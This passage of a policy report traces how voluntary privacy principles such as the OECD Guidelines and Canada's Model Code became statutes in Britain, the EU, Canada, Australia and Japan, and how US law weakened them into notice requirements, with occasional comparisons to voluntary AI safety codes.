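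8. **Accountability.** Whoever controls the data should answer for compliance with the other seven principles.

The Council of Europe's ministers adopted the text of a treaty, usually called Convention 108, six days before the OECD adopted the Guidelines. The treaty opened for signature in January 1981. Bing (1984), in *The Council of Europe Convention and the OECD Guidelines on Data Protection*, found the two documents remarkably similar, despite expecting a human rights organisation and a trade organisation to produce very different ones. They differed mainly in legal force and on a few points of substance.

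| | OECD Guidelines | Convention 108 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Recommendation | Treaty, binding on states that ratify it |
| Domestic statute | Optional | Needed before ratification where existing law falls short |
| Data covered | Personal data in general, though a state may apply them only to computers | Computerised files, though a state may add paper ones |
| Sensitive data | No special category | Safeguards for six kinds, including health, political opinions and criminal convictions |
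| Exports | Members should not restrict them, except to countries that do not substantially observe the Guidelines | Parties may not block transfers to one another on privacy grounds alone, with some exceptions |

The United States preferred the OECD to the Council of Europe, where it was only an observer. According to Lloyd, the OECD Guidelines ended up broadly in line with the US delegation's proposals. The Council's Convention would also have required a general law of the kind Congress had declined to pass in 1974. The American observer complained that the draft treaty regulated computing and hardly used the word "privacy". Several American commentators suspected European governments of protecting their own computer industries, while many Europeans thought American talk of free information flows protected the dominance of US companies. The two sides also differed on principle. Hunton Privacy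 Blog's *Justice Michael Kirby Offers Insights on the Future of International Privacy Law* (2010) reports that Kirby, looking back after thirty years, pointed to the tension between the American approach to free expression and European privacy protection.

The Guidelines were a recommendation, so governments could endorse them without legislating. The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council Concerning Guidelines Governing the Protection of Privacy* (1980) offered the principles as a basis for legislation in countries that had none. But the OECD's *Inventory of Instruments and Mechanisms Contributing to the Implementation and Enforcement* (1999) still included self-regulation, contracts and technology as ways to implement them.

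The Convention put more pressure on countries without a law. It guaranteed data flows only among its parties, so each party could still block transfers to any other country, which Lloyd calls putting a country "in data quarantine". The original text allowed such restrictions but did not require them, so McBride (1984) overstates it in *Citizen's Privacy and Data Banks* by writing that the Convention did not permit transfers to countries without comparable laws. A 2001 protocol, reprinted in the European Court of Human Rights' *Centrum för rättvisa v. Sweden*, added that requirement.

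### Britain legislates after twelve years

Britain had a set of privacy principles by 1972 but no statute until 1984, so we can examine what finally led its government to legislate. A bill introduced in 1969 by Kenneth Baker, a Member of Parliament, could have made Britain the first in the world to have such a law. It would have required computer users to register with an official and give people copies of their records, but it did not pass.

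The government then appointed a Committee on Privacy under Kenneth Younger. It confined the committee to the private sector and twice refused to widen its remit. The committee's report came out on 12 July 1972, according to Hansard (1972), the official record of Parliament. Under the report's ten principles, computer users should hold information for a specific purpose, collect no more than they needed, restrict access to it, set time limits for keeping it, correct mistakes and arrange for people to be told what was held about them. The other principles covered security, monitoring breaches, separating names from statistical data and taking care when recording value judgments.

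The committee wanted computer users to adopt these principles voluntarily. It had found little concrete evidence of abuse and saw no case for registration or licensing, though it asked for a statutory commission to watch developments and receive complaints. Hansard's *Privacy (Younger Report)* (1973) records the Home Secretary promising the government's conclusions on computers later that year. They appeared in December 1975, under a new Labour government. It decided that computer users could "no longer remain the sole judges" of their own safeguards and announced that it would legislate. A second committee, under Norman Lindop, worked out the details. In 1978 it proposed an independent authority and about fifty legally binding codes of practice for different kinds of user. The Labour government replied in January 1979 that it needed to consult further, and lost office that May.

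The Conservative government that followed disliked new public bodies and said nothing more until March 1981, two months after Convention 108 opened for signature, when it announced that it would legislate when it had an opportunity. Businesses had begun to worry. In 1980 a leading industrialist had written to *The Times* that countries with privacy laws were coming to see Britain as a "pirate offshore data haven". The Swedish authorities had already stopped several British companies from processing data for Swedish companies because Britain had no legal safeguards. The commercial director of Lucas Industries, a large manufacturer, predicted dramatic harm to the balance of payments, according to an MP's speech in Hansard (1982).

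Ministers were open about this motive. William Whitelaw, the Home Secretary, told the Commons in April 1983 that "we must not allow any excuse for sanctions against the United Kingdom" (Hansard, 1983). He added that this would have forced the government to legislate even if it had not thought the law right in itself. The Lord Chancellor had warned the House of Lords that January that without the bill the young information technology industry might be "strangled at birth". Lord Elwyn-Jones, replying for Labour in the same debate, said that the Convention had put "a pistol to the Government's head" (Hansard, 1983). In April, the Conservative Research Department's *The Data Protection Bill* (1983) explained that other countries could refuse to send data to Britain, and that companies would then move abroad.

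Some of this evidence should be discounted, because ministers had reason to stress trade when asking a party hostile to regulation to accept a new regulator, and Labour had reason to deny them credit for caring about privacy. The 1975 promise to legislate also came well before the Convention, so domestic concern was real. No one in these debates produced a figure for business already lost. But the two parties agreed about the cause, and the timing supports them. Twelve years of reports, private members' bills and public unease had produced no statute, and the government committed itself to legislating soon after companies joined the campaign. McBride describes an "unholy alliance" of the computer industry and the National Council for Civil Liberties. Warren and Dearnley likewise conclude in *Data protection legislation in the United Kingdom* (2005) that overseas laws and the need to remain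 at the centre of data traffic led Britain to legislate "albeit grudgingly".

An election interrupted the first bill, and the second became the Data Protection Act on 12 July 1984, exactly twelve years after the Younger report. The act required most computer users to register, gave people a right to see their data and created a Data Protection Registrar who could order users to comply with eight principles. Those principles followed the Convention, though ministers traced them back to Younger. Trade pressure therefore influenced the act's timing more than its principles.

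This pressure may also have limited how far the act went. McBride judged that the government was attempting at most the minimum needed to ratify the Convention. The government left out paper files, which the Convention made optional, and rejected Lindop's proposals for an authority and binding codes. Whitelaw replied that the exemptions for policing and similar work were narrower than the Convention allowed. In Hansard's *Data Protection Bill*, his successor, Leon Brittan, still called ratification the "central target" of the legislation and said it would admit Britain to a "European data protection club".

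Britain had passed the act to escape other countries' controls on data exports, but the act also gave the Registrar power to prohibit transfers to countries outside the Convention if the transfers were likely to lead to a breach of the principles.

### The adequacy rule

In 1990 several members of the European Community, including Italy, Spain, Belgium and Greece, still had no general privacy law, and data could not move freely among member states while some regulators distrusted the protections in other countries. The European Union adopted the Data Protection Directive in October 1995 to remove this obstacle. The directive required every member state to pass a law meeting common standards within three years, and in return forbade them to block transfers to one another on privacy grounds.

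The Directive introduced the adequacy rule, under which a company could generally send personal data outside the Union only to a country that ensured an "adequate" level of protection. The relevant factors included the kind of data, the purpose of the transfer, the receiving country's law and the professional rules followed there, so non-binding codes could help a country qualify. The European Commission, the Union's executive, could declare a country adequate, and that decision bound every member state. Without such a decision, a company needed an exception, such as the person's consent, or substitute safeguards, usually a contract in which the recipient promised to protect the data.

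Companies in countries without recognition had to arrange each kind of transfer separately, which gave them a reason to want a privacy law at home. Switzerland obtained recognition in 2000, Canada in 2001 after passing a statute partly in response to the Directive, Argentina in 2003, Israel in 2011, and Uruguay and New Zealand in 2012. By the end of 2025, the Commission had recognized only about fifteen countries and territories. Most countries with privacy laws trade with Europe without recognition, relying on contracts and exceptions.

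### Safe Harbor

The United States had no general privacy law that the European Commission could recognise as adequate, but it was too important a trading partner to cut off. The Commission and the US Department of Commerce therefore negotiated Safe Harbor, an arrangement for individual companies. An American company could join by publicly certifying each year that it followed seven principles: notice, choice, limits on passing data to third parties, security, data integrity, access and enforcement. Joining was voluntary, but the FTC could act against a company that broke the commitments it had certified. The Commission recognised the arrangement as adequate on 26 July 2000.

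Safe Harbor let American companies satisfy European regulators with a voluntary commitment, so they could receive European data without an American statute. The agreement came two months after the FTC asked for a general privacy law, and it removed a commercial reason for companies to support one. There is no direct evidence that it changed votes in Congress, but similar trade pressure had turned companies in Britain into advocates of legislation.

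The Safe Harbor arrangement lasted fifteen years. In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the National Security Agency, disclosed that American intelligence agencies had extensive access to data held by internet companies. Max Schrems, an Austrian law student, then complained to the Irish regulator about Facebook's transfers of data to the United States. The regulator refused to investigate because the European Commission had already found Safe Harbor adequate. An Irish court referred the case to the European Court of Justice, which declared the Commission's decision invalid on 6 October 2015.

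The court held that "adequate" meant protection essentially equivalent to that in the Union. Safe Harbor bound the companies that joined it but not the American government, whose national security demands overrode the seven principles. Europeans also had no effective remedy in court. The judges found these problems sufficient to invalidate Safe Harbor without examining the principles themselves, and companies could not have fixed them by keeping their promises.

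Congress did pass the Judicial Redress Act in February 2016, at the height of these disputes. It allowed citizens of designated foreign countries to sue federal agencies under parts of the Privacy Act of 1974. Like the Privacy Act, it did not regulate companies. Privacy Shield replaced Safe Harbor in 2016, but a court struck it down in 2020. A third arrangement dates from 2023 and relies on a presidential order limiting surveillance. The EU's General Court rejected a challenge to it in September 2025.

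### A directly applicable regulation

The Directive set results that member states had to achieve, but each had to write its own statute, and the statutes differed. In 2016 the Union replaced it with the General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied directly to companies and public bodies since 25 May 2018. National parliaments now mostly fill gaps in the regulation. Sweden, the first country with a national privacy law, replaced its general statute in May 2018 with an act that only complements the regulation, according to Linklaters' *Data Protected Sweden*.

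The regulation kept the adequacy rule and added fines of up to 4% of a company's worldwide turnover. It also applies to foreign companies that offer goods or services to people in the Union or monitor their behaviour there, even if the company's own country has no privacy law. The rules may soon change again, since the Commission proposed reforms to the regulation at the end of 2025, according to TerraLex's *Global Trends in Privacy and Data Protection 2026* (2026).

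Graham Greenleaf, an Australian legal scholar who has counted national privacy laws for many years, found 172 countries with such laws by March 2025 (*172 countries with data privacy laws*, 2025). An average of 3.3 countries a year have joined the list since 1973, and 5.4 a year since 2020. In a companion survey, Greenleaf concludes for the first time that revisions of existing laws now matter more than new laws in countries that had none (*Global data privacy laws 2025*, 2025).

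Totals depend on what the researcher counts. After reviewing new laws from the second half of 2024, Apacible-Bernardo and Bushey counted 28 fewer countries than Greenleaf in *Data protection and privacy laws now in effect in 144 countries*. IAPP's *Notes on the updated Global Privacy Law and DPA Directory* later reported 179 jurisdictions out of 240. At Greenleaf's rate of about five new countries a year, new laws could explain only a small part of the increase from 144, so most of it probably comes from a change in what IAPP counted.

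### Rival explanations

Colin Bennett's *Regulating Privacy* (1992) compared Sweden, West Germany, Britain and the United States, and asked why their laws contained such similar principles when their political systems differed so much. Bennett considered several routes to convergence: facing the same technology, copying one another, sharing a small network of experts, harmonising rules through international bodies, and "penetration", in which outside actors force a country to conform. The shared technology and the expert network explain the common content well. They also fit the dates, since Gellman finds that international agreement on the principles was in place by the late 1970s, long before the adequacy rule. But they do not explain why Britain took twelve years to enact principles that its own experts had been among the first to write, which penetration explains better.

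In *Protectors of Privacy* (2008), Abraham Newman attributes the Directive mainly to national regulators. The European Commission had shown little interest in a privacy directive during the 1980s, and much of industry opposed one. But the early statutes had created independent authorities, some with power to stop data leaving the country, and these authorities lobbied together for European rules. In 1989 the French regulator refused to let Fiat's French office send employee data to Italy, which had no privacy law, until the company signed a contract promising French standards of protection. Such refusals threatened the single European market, and in 1990 the Commission proposed a directive. Newman's account explains why the Directive came when it did, which the size of the European market cannot explain. It also shows that giving power to regulators in one set of statutes can help to produce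 the next.

Anu Bradford's *The Brussels Effect* (2020) emphasised the European market. Foreign companies will not give up European customers, and many find it cheaper to follow one strict standard everywhere than to run separate systems. Once they comply, they have less reason to oppose similar laws at home and may even ask for them, so that domestic competitors face the same costs. This argument fits the years after 1995 better than the years before, since Sweden, which alarmed British companies in the 1970s, was a small country outside the European Community. The United States also fits the argument poorly, because its companies have as much at stake in Europe as any, yet their government obtained three special arrangements and Congress passed no general privacy law. Apparently, a country with a large enough market of its own can negotiate instead of passing the kind of law a smaller country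 would need.

The three theories mostly explain different parts of the history, and none explains why all 172 countries legislated. CEPA, a policy institute that tracks the spread of the EU regulation, attributes European-style laws partly to concerns other countries share with Europe and partly to the wish to keep data flowing. The small number of adequacy decisions suggests that the trade motive was often weaker than it had been in Britain, or that governments legislated hoping for recognition they never received.

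Other governments now restrict data exports too, but their restrictions don't always reward countries for passing privacy laws. Chambers' *Data Protection & Privacy 2026* (2026) describes American national security rules that limit transfers of bulk sensitive data to designated "countries of concern". A country cannot get off that list by passing a privacy statute, so the restriction gives its legislature no reason to pass one.

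## Voluntary codes written into statute: Canada, Australia and Japan

Trade pressure gave governments a reason to pass privacy statutes, but Canada, Australia and Japan based the text of theirs on existing voluntary rules for companies. Canada is the closest privacy precedent for AI safety frameworks, because companies there helped write the rules and Parliament then enacted them in full.

### The Model Code

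In 1992 the Canadian Standards Association, which writes technical standards for products and services, convened a committee of business, consumer, labour and government representatives to draft a voluntary code for handling personal data. At the time, no general law governed how Canadian companies handled such data, and the Privacy Act of 1983 bound only the federal government. According to *Bill C-54* (Craig, 1999), a briefing for members of Parliament, the committee finished in 1995. The Model Code for the Protection of Personal Information came out in 1996 as an official national standard.

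The committee started from the OECD Guidelines, as the law professor Scassa explains in *Text and Context*. The Code's ten principles cover accountability; identifying purposes; consent; limiting collection; limiting use, disclosure and retention; accuracy; safeguards; openness; individual access; and challenging compliance. Unlike the OECD text, the Code gives consent and the right to challenge compliance their own principles. In a 1996 government report that Scassa quotes, Colin Bennett called the Code a model that any organisation could adapt to its circumstances, and stressed the consensus behind it.

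The Minister of Industry, John Manley, promised a privacy law for the private sector the year the Code was published, so there was little time to see how well the Code worked as a voluntary measure.

### Why legislation followed so soon

Manley introduced Bill C-54 on 1 October 1998. It lapsed when the parliamentary session ended, but the government reintroduced it, and it became the Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act (PIPEDA) on 13 April 2000.

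The European Directive is the best-supported explanation for why Canada legislated quickly. *Powers and Functions of the Ombudsman* (Houle and Sossin, 2010), a study commissioned by Canada's Privacy Commissioner, dates the first real pressure on Canadian authorities to the Directive's adoption in 1995. According to the study, the law was federal because the government thought that waiting for each province would take too long, even though the provinces had a stronger constitutional claim to the subject. In later committee testimony, reproduced on openparliament.ca, Scassa also said that Canada had needed a law quickly because of concern over cross-border data flows.

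The bill was also part of an electronic commerce strategy that Prime Minister Jean Chrétien had announced nine days before the bill was introduced. A government discussion paper that January had reported that over half of Canadians thought the "information highway" was reducing their privacy, and argued that common rules would build consumers' confidence. Scassa sees the same priority in the bill's design, which joined the privacy rules to unrelated provisions on electronic documents and signatures. Houle and Sossin go further, saying that the law's primary function was to regulate commerce, not to protect privacy as a right. But Manley had promised a law two years before the strategy appeared, so the strategy probably explains the bill's timing and packaging better than it explains the original decision to legislate.

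Quebec had made its own rules binding on companies in 1994, the only jurisdiction in North America to have done so. Its statute was stricter than the Model Code, requiring valid consent before a company collected data or passed them to a third party, whereas the Code accepted implied consent for less sensitive information. Houle and Sossin think such differences partly explain why the federal government wanted a common standard, and Manley complained to Parliament of a "patchwork" of laws and codes. PIPEDA did not remove the difference, because it gives way inside any province whose own law is substantially similar, and Quebec kept its statute. The federal government could hope to prevent further divergence, but it had no secure power to override Quebec's rules.

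Some companies wanted their competitors bound too. The Canadian Direct Marketing Association, many of whose members traded in mailing lists, called for a national law in 1995. The government took up the argument in its discussion paper, saying that misuse of personal information should not bring a competitive advantage. The stage theory predicts that companies already following a code will want their competitors bound. Yet Houle and Sossin say only that large federally regulated companies were "likely" to favour national standards, and Scassa says the government had to win business over. She testified that the government built the law around the Code because companies in Canada and the United States would accept it more readily. Companies therefore seem to have made the law easier to pass, but they don't seem to have been the main reason for it.

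Any members of the drafting committee who hoped to prevent legislation failed almost at once, but the committee did influence what Parliament enacted. Houle and Sossin cite critics who thought that business views dominated a short consultation. The government published its consultation paper in January 1998 and closed submissions on 27 March. Some of Houle and Sossin's interviewees said that industry regarded the law's mild enforcement as a "victory". A voluntary code can therefore benefit its drafters even when a statute follows, because legislators in a hurry will start from whatever text is ready.

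### What Parliament did to the text

Parliament attached the Model Code to the act as Schedule 1 and required organisations to comply with it. Craig called this design unusual because most of the substantive rules are in the schedule rather than the act's own sections.

The Code used "shall" for some instructions and "should" for others, as technical standards conventionally do. The difference mattered little while the whole Code was voluntary, but clause 5(2) of the bill gave the difference legal effect by providing that "should" indicates a recommendation and imposes no obligation. The schedule to the Government of Canada's *Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act* (2000) contains about a dozen of these optional instructions.

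| Subject | What an organisation must do | What the schedule only recommends |
|---|---|---|
| Purposes | Identify them by the time it collects the data | Specify them to the person by that time |
| Consent | Obtain it without deception | Generally seek express consent for sensitive data |
| Retention | Keep data only as long as necessary, and have procedures for destroying them | Destroy, erase or anonymise data it no longer needs |
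| Security | Use safeguards that suit the data's sensitivity | Include physical, organisational and technological measures |
| Access | Tell people which third parties have, or may have, received their data | Be as specific as possible about who they are |

The retention rules, for example, require a company to have procedures for destroying old data but only recommend destroying it, even though the principle above them forbids keeping data longer than necessary. A lawyer could argue that the prohibition already makes destruction mandatory, or that the recommendation weakens the prohibition.

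The Code required consent "except where inappropriate" and gave examples, such as medical emergencies and fraud investigations. Clause 7 of the bill replaced this open exception with a list. An organisation could collect data without consent if, for instance, this was clearly in the person's interests and it could not get consent in time, or if asking would compromise an investigation. It could disclose data without consent to collect a debt, obey a subpoena or respond to an emergency. At a late stage Manley added disclosures to government bodies that requested data for law enforcement, including the enforcement of foreign law, or that suspected a connection with national security. The list made the exception more predictable, but it also gave the state access to personal data on terms that the drafting committee had not written.

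Parliament also strengthened the Code in other ways. The Code told organisations to answer access requests within "a reasonable time", which the act changed to 30 days, with limited extensions. The act also protects employees who report violations. Clause 5(3) restricts every organisation to purposes that a reasonable person would consider appropriate, so a company cannot justify a use of data merely by announcing it in advance. Craig noted that the EU Directive and Quebec's civil code worded similar limits more strongly.

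Most of the text remained as general as before. Scassa argued in *Text and Context*, as the act was about to take effect, that the generality that suits a model code may be a flaw in enforceable legislation. A bank and a video rental shop would have to work out from the same sentences what kind of consent to seek. The act did not allow regulations or officially approved codes to add detail for particular industries. Ontario's government, which was planning its own law, objected that some elements of the Code were unsuitable for a statute. It intended to keep the clear requirements and leave out recommendations about process, but it never passed a general private-sector law.

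The courts soon faced the problem Scassa had described. In *Englander v. Telus*, a 2004 case about telephone directories, the Federal Court of Appeal said that the schedule's non-legal drafting did not suit the usual rigorous interpretation, so it relied on flexibility and common sense instead. Judges could still apply the text, but companies had less certainty than a statute normally gives them. As with California's AI act, legislation had increased obligation far more than precision.

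### A commissioner who could not give orders

In January 2001 the act began to cover federally regulated companies, such as banks and airlines, and sales of personal data across provincial borders. Its coverage expanded in January 2004 to commercial activity generally, except in provinces with similar laws.

Parliament made the existing Privacy Commissioner, who works as an ombudsman, responsible for enforcement. The Commissioner can investigate complaints, summon witnesses, compel evidence, audit organisations and publish findings, but cannot fine a company for breaking the principles or order it to change its conduct. If a company rejects a recommendation, the Commissioner or the complainant must ask the Federal Court for an order.

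Bruce Phillips, the Commissioner when Parliament debated the bill, did not want more power. He argued that a company facing a possible order would call its lawyers, whereas one facing only a discussion would help find a solution. He also thought that publicity gave the office enough leverage. Houle and Sossin report a less favourable explanation from Christopher Berzins, a critic of the model. His seven reasons for the choice included the government's wish to keep organised business on its side and privacy advocates' willingness to give up strong enforcement in return for a law.

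Publicity worked best against well-known companies. In 2009 the Commissioner investigated 24 allegations against Facebook and found eight violations, four of which the company had already remedied. The report attracted international attention, and a month later Facebook agreed to further changes. But in most cases the office published only a summary without the company's name. This gave up much of the pressure Phillips had relied on, and other companies could learn little from the result.

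The people Houle and Sossin interviewed thought that the ombudsman had done well with banks, insurers and other large companies, which employ privacy specialists and fear bad publicity, but much less well with small businesses. Small businesses make up about 85% of all businesses in Canada, and many saw privacy as a cost with little benefit. A March 2010 survey by the polling firm EKOS supports this view, finding that small businesses were less likely to know about privacy laws, to have a privacy policy or to follow the one they had.

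In the same survey, over two-thirds of companies said PIPEDA had made them more concerned about protecting customers' information, over half said it had improved security, and a third said it had reduced breaches. These answers are self-reported, and a company can say it is more concerned without complying with the law. A study by the Canadian Internet Policy and Public Interest Clinic, an advocacy group at the University of Ottawa, found widespread non-compliance. Houle and Sossin describe their research as exploratory and offer no measurements from before 2001, so it can't show how much the statute improved on the voluntary Code.

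They recommended a limited power to fine, aimed mainly at small and medium-sized businesses. Commissioners in Alberta and British Columbia could issue orders, and experience there suggested that this power improved compliance even when they seldom used it. A parliamentary committee had advised against order-making powers in 2007, and the government had said it needed more data before making radical changes.

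Canada had no trade reason to hurry either. In 2006 the European Commission confirmed that PIPEDA provided adequate protection, and it accepted access to the Federal Court as compensation for the Commissioner's lack of enforcement powers. The pressure that had helped to produce the statute did not extend to strong enforcement.

### Replacing the schedule

Scassa told the parliamentary committee that Canada was now "mature enough" to abandon the Code and fix the statute. Each amendment had made it harder to read the schedule alongside the sections that modified it. Governments have since tried three times to replace the privacy part of PIPEDA. Bill C-11, introduced in November 2020, died when an election was called the following August. Bill C-27, introduced in June 2022, died in January 2025 when the government ended the parliamentary session.

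Evan Solomon, the Minister of Artificial Intelligence and Digital Innovation, introduced the third attempt, Bill C-36, on 15 June 2026. It would repeal Part 1 of PIPEDA and enact a separate Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act. According to Fasken's *Bill C-36* (2026), the new act would codify the existing principles and still rely on consent. Its own sections would set out companies' duties, without an attached code or a clause separating the code's rules from its recommendations. Gowling WLG's *Ottawa tables long awaited federal privacy reform legislation* adds that the bill recognises privacy as a fundamental right. Unlike C-27, the bill contains no AI act, so it would give no statutory force to Canada's voluntary code for AI developers.

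Bill C-36 would change enforcement more than the principles. A new Digital Safety and Data Protection Commission would take over oversight of the private sector from the Privacy Commissioner. The Next Web's *Canada wants to stop companies from using your data to charge you* puts the maximum fine at C$25 million or 5% of global revenue, while Rijo (2026), in *Canada's Bill C-36 sets $10 million privacy fines as Parliament returns*, gives C$10 million or 3%. Both may be right, since C-27 had the lower limit for administrative penalties and the higher one for serious offences, and C-36 probably does the same.

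Members of Parliament were beginning to study the bill on 1 December 2026 (Morin, *Le projet de loi C-36 à l'étude*, 2026). The Bloc Québécois, an opposition party, supports it in principle but objects that the privacy commissioner would answer only to the government. Even if Parliament passes the bill, companies may not have to comply until about 2030, when Parliament Audit, citing the law professor Michael Geist, expects it to take effect (*Canada's New Privacy Bill Carries the Biggest Penalties in Its History*, 2026). That would be three decades after Parliament enacted the Code.

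### Australia

Australia's Privacy Act of 1988 covered federal agencies, and an amendment soon extended it to credit reporting. In 1996 the government proposed to cover the rest of the private sector, but Prime Minister John Howard abandoned the plan in March 1997 because of the cost to business. Howard offered the Privacy Commissioner's help with voluntary codes instead. The Commissioner, Moira Scollay, consulted companies and consumer groups and published the National Principles for the Fair Handling of Personal Information in February 1998.

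Within the year the government changed its mind, announcing in December 1998 that it would legislate. Houle and Sossin attribute the Australian law, like the Canadian one, to the EU Directive. Domestic pressure also mattered, since the state of Victoria was preparing its own statute and national companies did not want a different law in each state. Parliament passed the private-sector amendments in December 2000, and they took effect a year later. Their ten National Privacy Principles closely followed the Commissioner's voluntary text.

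The government called its approach "light touch". The act exempted most businesses with a yearly turnover of A$3 million or less, which by common estimates meant more than nine in ten businesses. It also exempted employers' records about their staff, political parties and journalism. An industry could replace the statutory principles with its own code if the Commissioner approved it. This is a form of co-regulation, in which a statute sets broad duties and a code drafted with industry supplies the detail. Only a handful of industries adopted a code. The statutory principles that applied to the rest were already general, so those industries had little to gain from drafting their own.

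Australia lost some of the trade benefit because of the exemptions. The EU's privacy regulators criticised the exemptions for small businesses and employee records in 2001, and by the end of 2025 the European Commission still had not recognised Australian law as adequate. A 2024 reform act left the small-business exemption in place.

### Japan

In Japan, ministries wrote the voluntary rules. The Ministry of International Trade and Industry issued privacy guidelines for companies in 1989, a year after the country passed a statute on government computer records, and revised them in 1997 to take account of the EU Directive. From 1998, companies that followed the rules could display a "Privacy Mark". The push for a statute came largely from public concern about the privacy risks of a national network of resident registers, which the legislature approved in 1999. A first bill failed after news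 organisations objected that it would restrict reporting. The Act on the Protection of Personal Information passed in May 2003 and took full effect in April 2005. It exempted businesses that held data on 5,000 people or fewer. The ministries responsible for each industry enforced the Act and continued to issue guidelines explaining it. An independent commission took over enforcement in 2017, when the exemption for small databases also ended.

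### What the three cases share

All three countries regulated their own governments first and left companies to voluntary rules. When they later regulated companies, they had a text that businesses already knew, which made a statute quicker to draft and easier to accept. The voluntary period lasted four years in Canada, less than three in Australia and about fourteen in Japan.

The main pressures on the three governments to legislate were foreign trade, competing state or provincial laws, and public distrust of new computer networks. None of the governments appears to have acted mainly because someone had measured compliance with the voluntary rules and found it too low, which was the FTC's argument in 2000. The stage theory is therefore right about the sequence and the source of the text, but wrong, at least in these cases, about what leads governments to legislate.

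Each government also made its law acceptable to business by keeping enforcement weak or treating small companies leniently, and later governments were slow to change these terms. Australia introduced civil penalties for serious or repeated breaches in 2014, and Japan gave enforcement to a single regulator in 2017, each about fourteen years after passing its statute. Canada's Privacy Commissioner still cannot fine companies for violating the principles that industry helped to write.

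## What the privacy principles lost and gained in becoming law

Canada's Parliament enacted a voluntary code almost in full. American consumer policy kept roughly half of the OECD's eight principles, while European law kept all eight and made most of them stricter. Schwartz and Solove's *Overview of Fair Information Practice Principles (FIPPs)* quotes the codes and the laws side by side.

### The principles beside the laws

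The 1973 code and the OECD Guidelines overlap, but they differ on collection and later use. Only the OECD Guidelines limit collection. The 1973 committee doubted that anyone could set useful criteria for when an organisation should create a records system, and only listed questions for planners to ask themselves. The 1973 code was stricter on later use. It required consent for any new purpose unless a statute provided otherwise, whereas the OECD Guidelines also allowed purposes "not incompatible" with the original one. The rule on later use had therefore loosened before most countries passed privacy laws.

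The table compares the Privacy Act with the 1973 code, including the code's proposed penalties, and the rest with the OECD text. "Strengthened" includes duties that the earlier text lacked. The FTC's four principles never became a statute.

| Principle | US Privacy Act (1974) | FTC's four principles (2000) | Canada's act (2000) | EU regulation (2016) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collection limitation (OECD only) | Strengthened: only relevant and necessary data | Dropped | Kept | Strengthened: all processing needs a legal ground |
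| Data quality (both) | Kept | Weakened: part of security | Kept | Kept |
| Purpose specification (OECD only) | Strengthened: agencies must state purposes | Weakened: part of notice | Kept | Kept |
| Use limitation (both) | Weakened: "routine use" exception | Weakened: choice about further uses | Kept, with listed exceptions | Kept |
| Security (both) | Kept | Kept | Strengthened: breach notification since 2018 | Strengthened: breach notification |
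| Openness (both) | Kept: public notice of each system | Weakened: notice on the website | Kept | Strengthened: detailed information for each person |
| Individual participation (both) | Kept, except in exempt systems | Kept | Strengthened: 30-day deadline | Strengthened: portability and wider erasure |
| Accountability (OECD; penalties proposed in 1973) | Weakened: lawsuits for narrower damages | Dropped from the list | Kept, without fines | Strengthened: regulators and fines |

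### How limits became notices

In 1998 the FTC reviewed American, Canadian and European privacy codes. *Fair Information Practice Principles*, a chapter of its report to Congress that year, named five "core principles" common to all: notice, choice, access, integrity and security, and enforcement. By 2000 the FTC counted four and treated enforcement as a separate "critical component".

Cate (2006), in *The Failure of Fair Information Practice Principles*, objected that the FTC's short list left out most of what the earlier codes required. Every item on it except security was procedural. Cate slightly overstates the case in saying that data quality is completely missing, because the 1998 text said that data must be accurate as well as secure. But the limits on collection and use had changed fundamentally. The OECD text limits how data can be used and makes consent an exception, whereas the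 FTC's version let a company collect whatever it liked if its notice was accurate, and consumers who objected could decline further uses or go elsewhere.

The FTC's legal powers help explain the change. It could enforce a company's posted policy, so it had good reason to want policies posted. Congress took a similar approach in the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999. According to Cate, the act contains only three real restrictions: financial companies may not give account numbers to outsiders for marketing, nobody may obtain their customers' data under false pretences, and the companies must respect a customer's refusal to have data passed to outsiders for marketing. Most of the act's other privacy requirements concern notices.

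Few people read privacy notices. In 2002 an average of 0.3% of Yahoo's users looked at its privacy policy, rising to 1% during a public row over changes to it. Financial companies had mailed about two billion notices by July 2001, at an estimated cost of $2–5 billion. By mid-August fewer than 5% of consumers had opted out, and in a September survey 35% could not recall receiving a notice, although the average American had received a dozen or more. Experts could not agree on what a clear notice looked like. In June 2001 the chairman of a California legislative committee cited American Express's notice as a model, and three weeks later *USA Today* used it as its first example of a notice that was hard to understand.

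Cate collected these figures to argue against broad consent rules, and several came from companies that would have had to ask for consent. By 2009 Cate was also advising a policy centre at the law firm Hunton & Williams. The low opt-out rate is more ambiguous than the readership figures, since some customers may not have minded the sharing. Reidenberg (2015) found that notice cannot cure some privacy wrongs, so better drafting would not solve the whole problem.

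American policy kept some limits. The federal health privacy rules, which Cate presents as another example of complicated notice and consent, also require hospitals and insurers to limit most uses and disclosures to the minimum necessary information. Hartzog and Solove (2014), in *The Scope and Potential of FTC Data Protection*, point out that the FTC's authority was never confined to broken promises, because it can also act against unfair practices and enforce specific statutes. In 2012 the FTC recommended "reasonable collection limits" to companies, but it had no general power to impose them.

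### Routine uses and exempt agencies

The U.S. Department of Justice's *"Routine Uses" and Exemptions* explains that the Privacy Act bars an agency from disclosing a record to any person or other agency without the written request or consent of the individual concerned, unless one of twelve exceptions applies. One exception is for a "routine use", which the U.S. Code defines as a use of the record "compatible with the purpose for which it was collected".

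An agency creates a routine use by describing it in the *Federal Register*, the government's official journal, and allowing 30 days for comments. It does not need permission from a court or from the people in the records. According to APDU (2026), an association of people who use public data, the act does not define "compatible", so the meaning depends on the agency, the White House budget office and the courts. Some routine uses are close to the original purpose, as when an agency sends employees' data to a payroll contractor. Others protect a programme, as when Medicare gives records to prosecutors investigating fraud. Agencies also use the routine-use exception for disclosures that other federal laws require. A record can lose the act's protection once it has gone to Congress or the National Security Council.

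An agency that wants to share data therefore writes its own permission. The 1973 committee had warned against this in *Recommended Safeguards for Administrative Personal Data Systems*, a chapter of its report. It thought the code would fail if organisations were "left free to decide for themselves" when to follow it, and wanted only legislators to grant exemptions. *Gutting the Privacy Act* (2021) describes the routine use exception as a "loophole" and the published notices as tools for "opting out" of the act.

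Courts have set some limits. In one case, the Naval Investigative Service had given the file of a criminal investigation to a Marine reservist's civilian employer, another federal agency. A federal appeals court held in 1989 that this was not a valid routine use, because the two agencies' purposes lacked a "meaningful degree of convergence". But people can bring such a lawsuit only after the harm is done, and only if they find out about the disclosure. Congress tightened one form of sharing in 1988, when it required agencies to sign written agreements before comparing their databases by computer, but it still allowed the comparisons.

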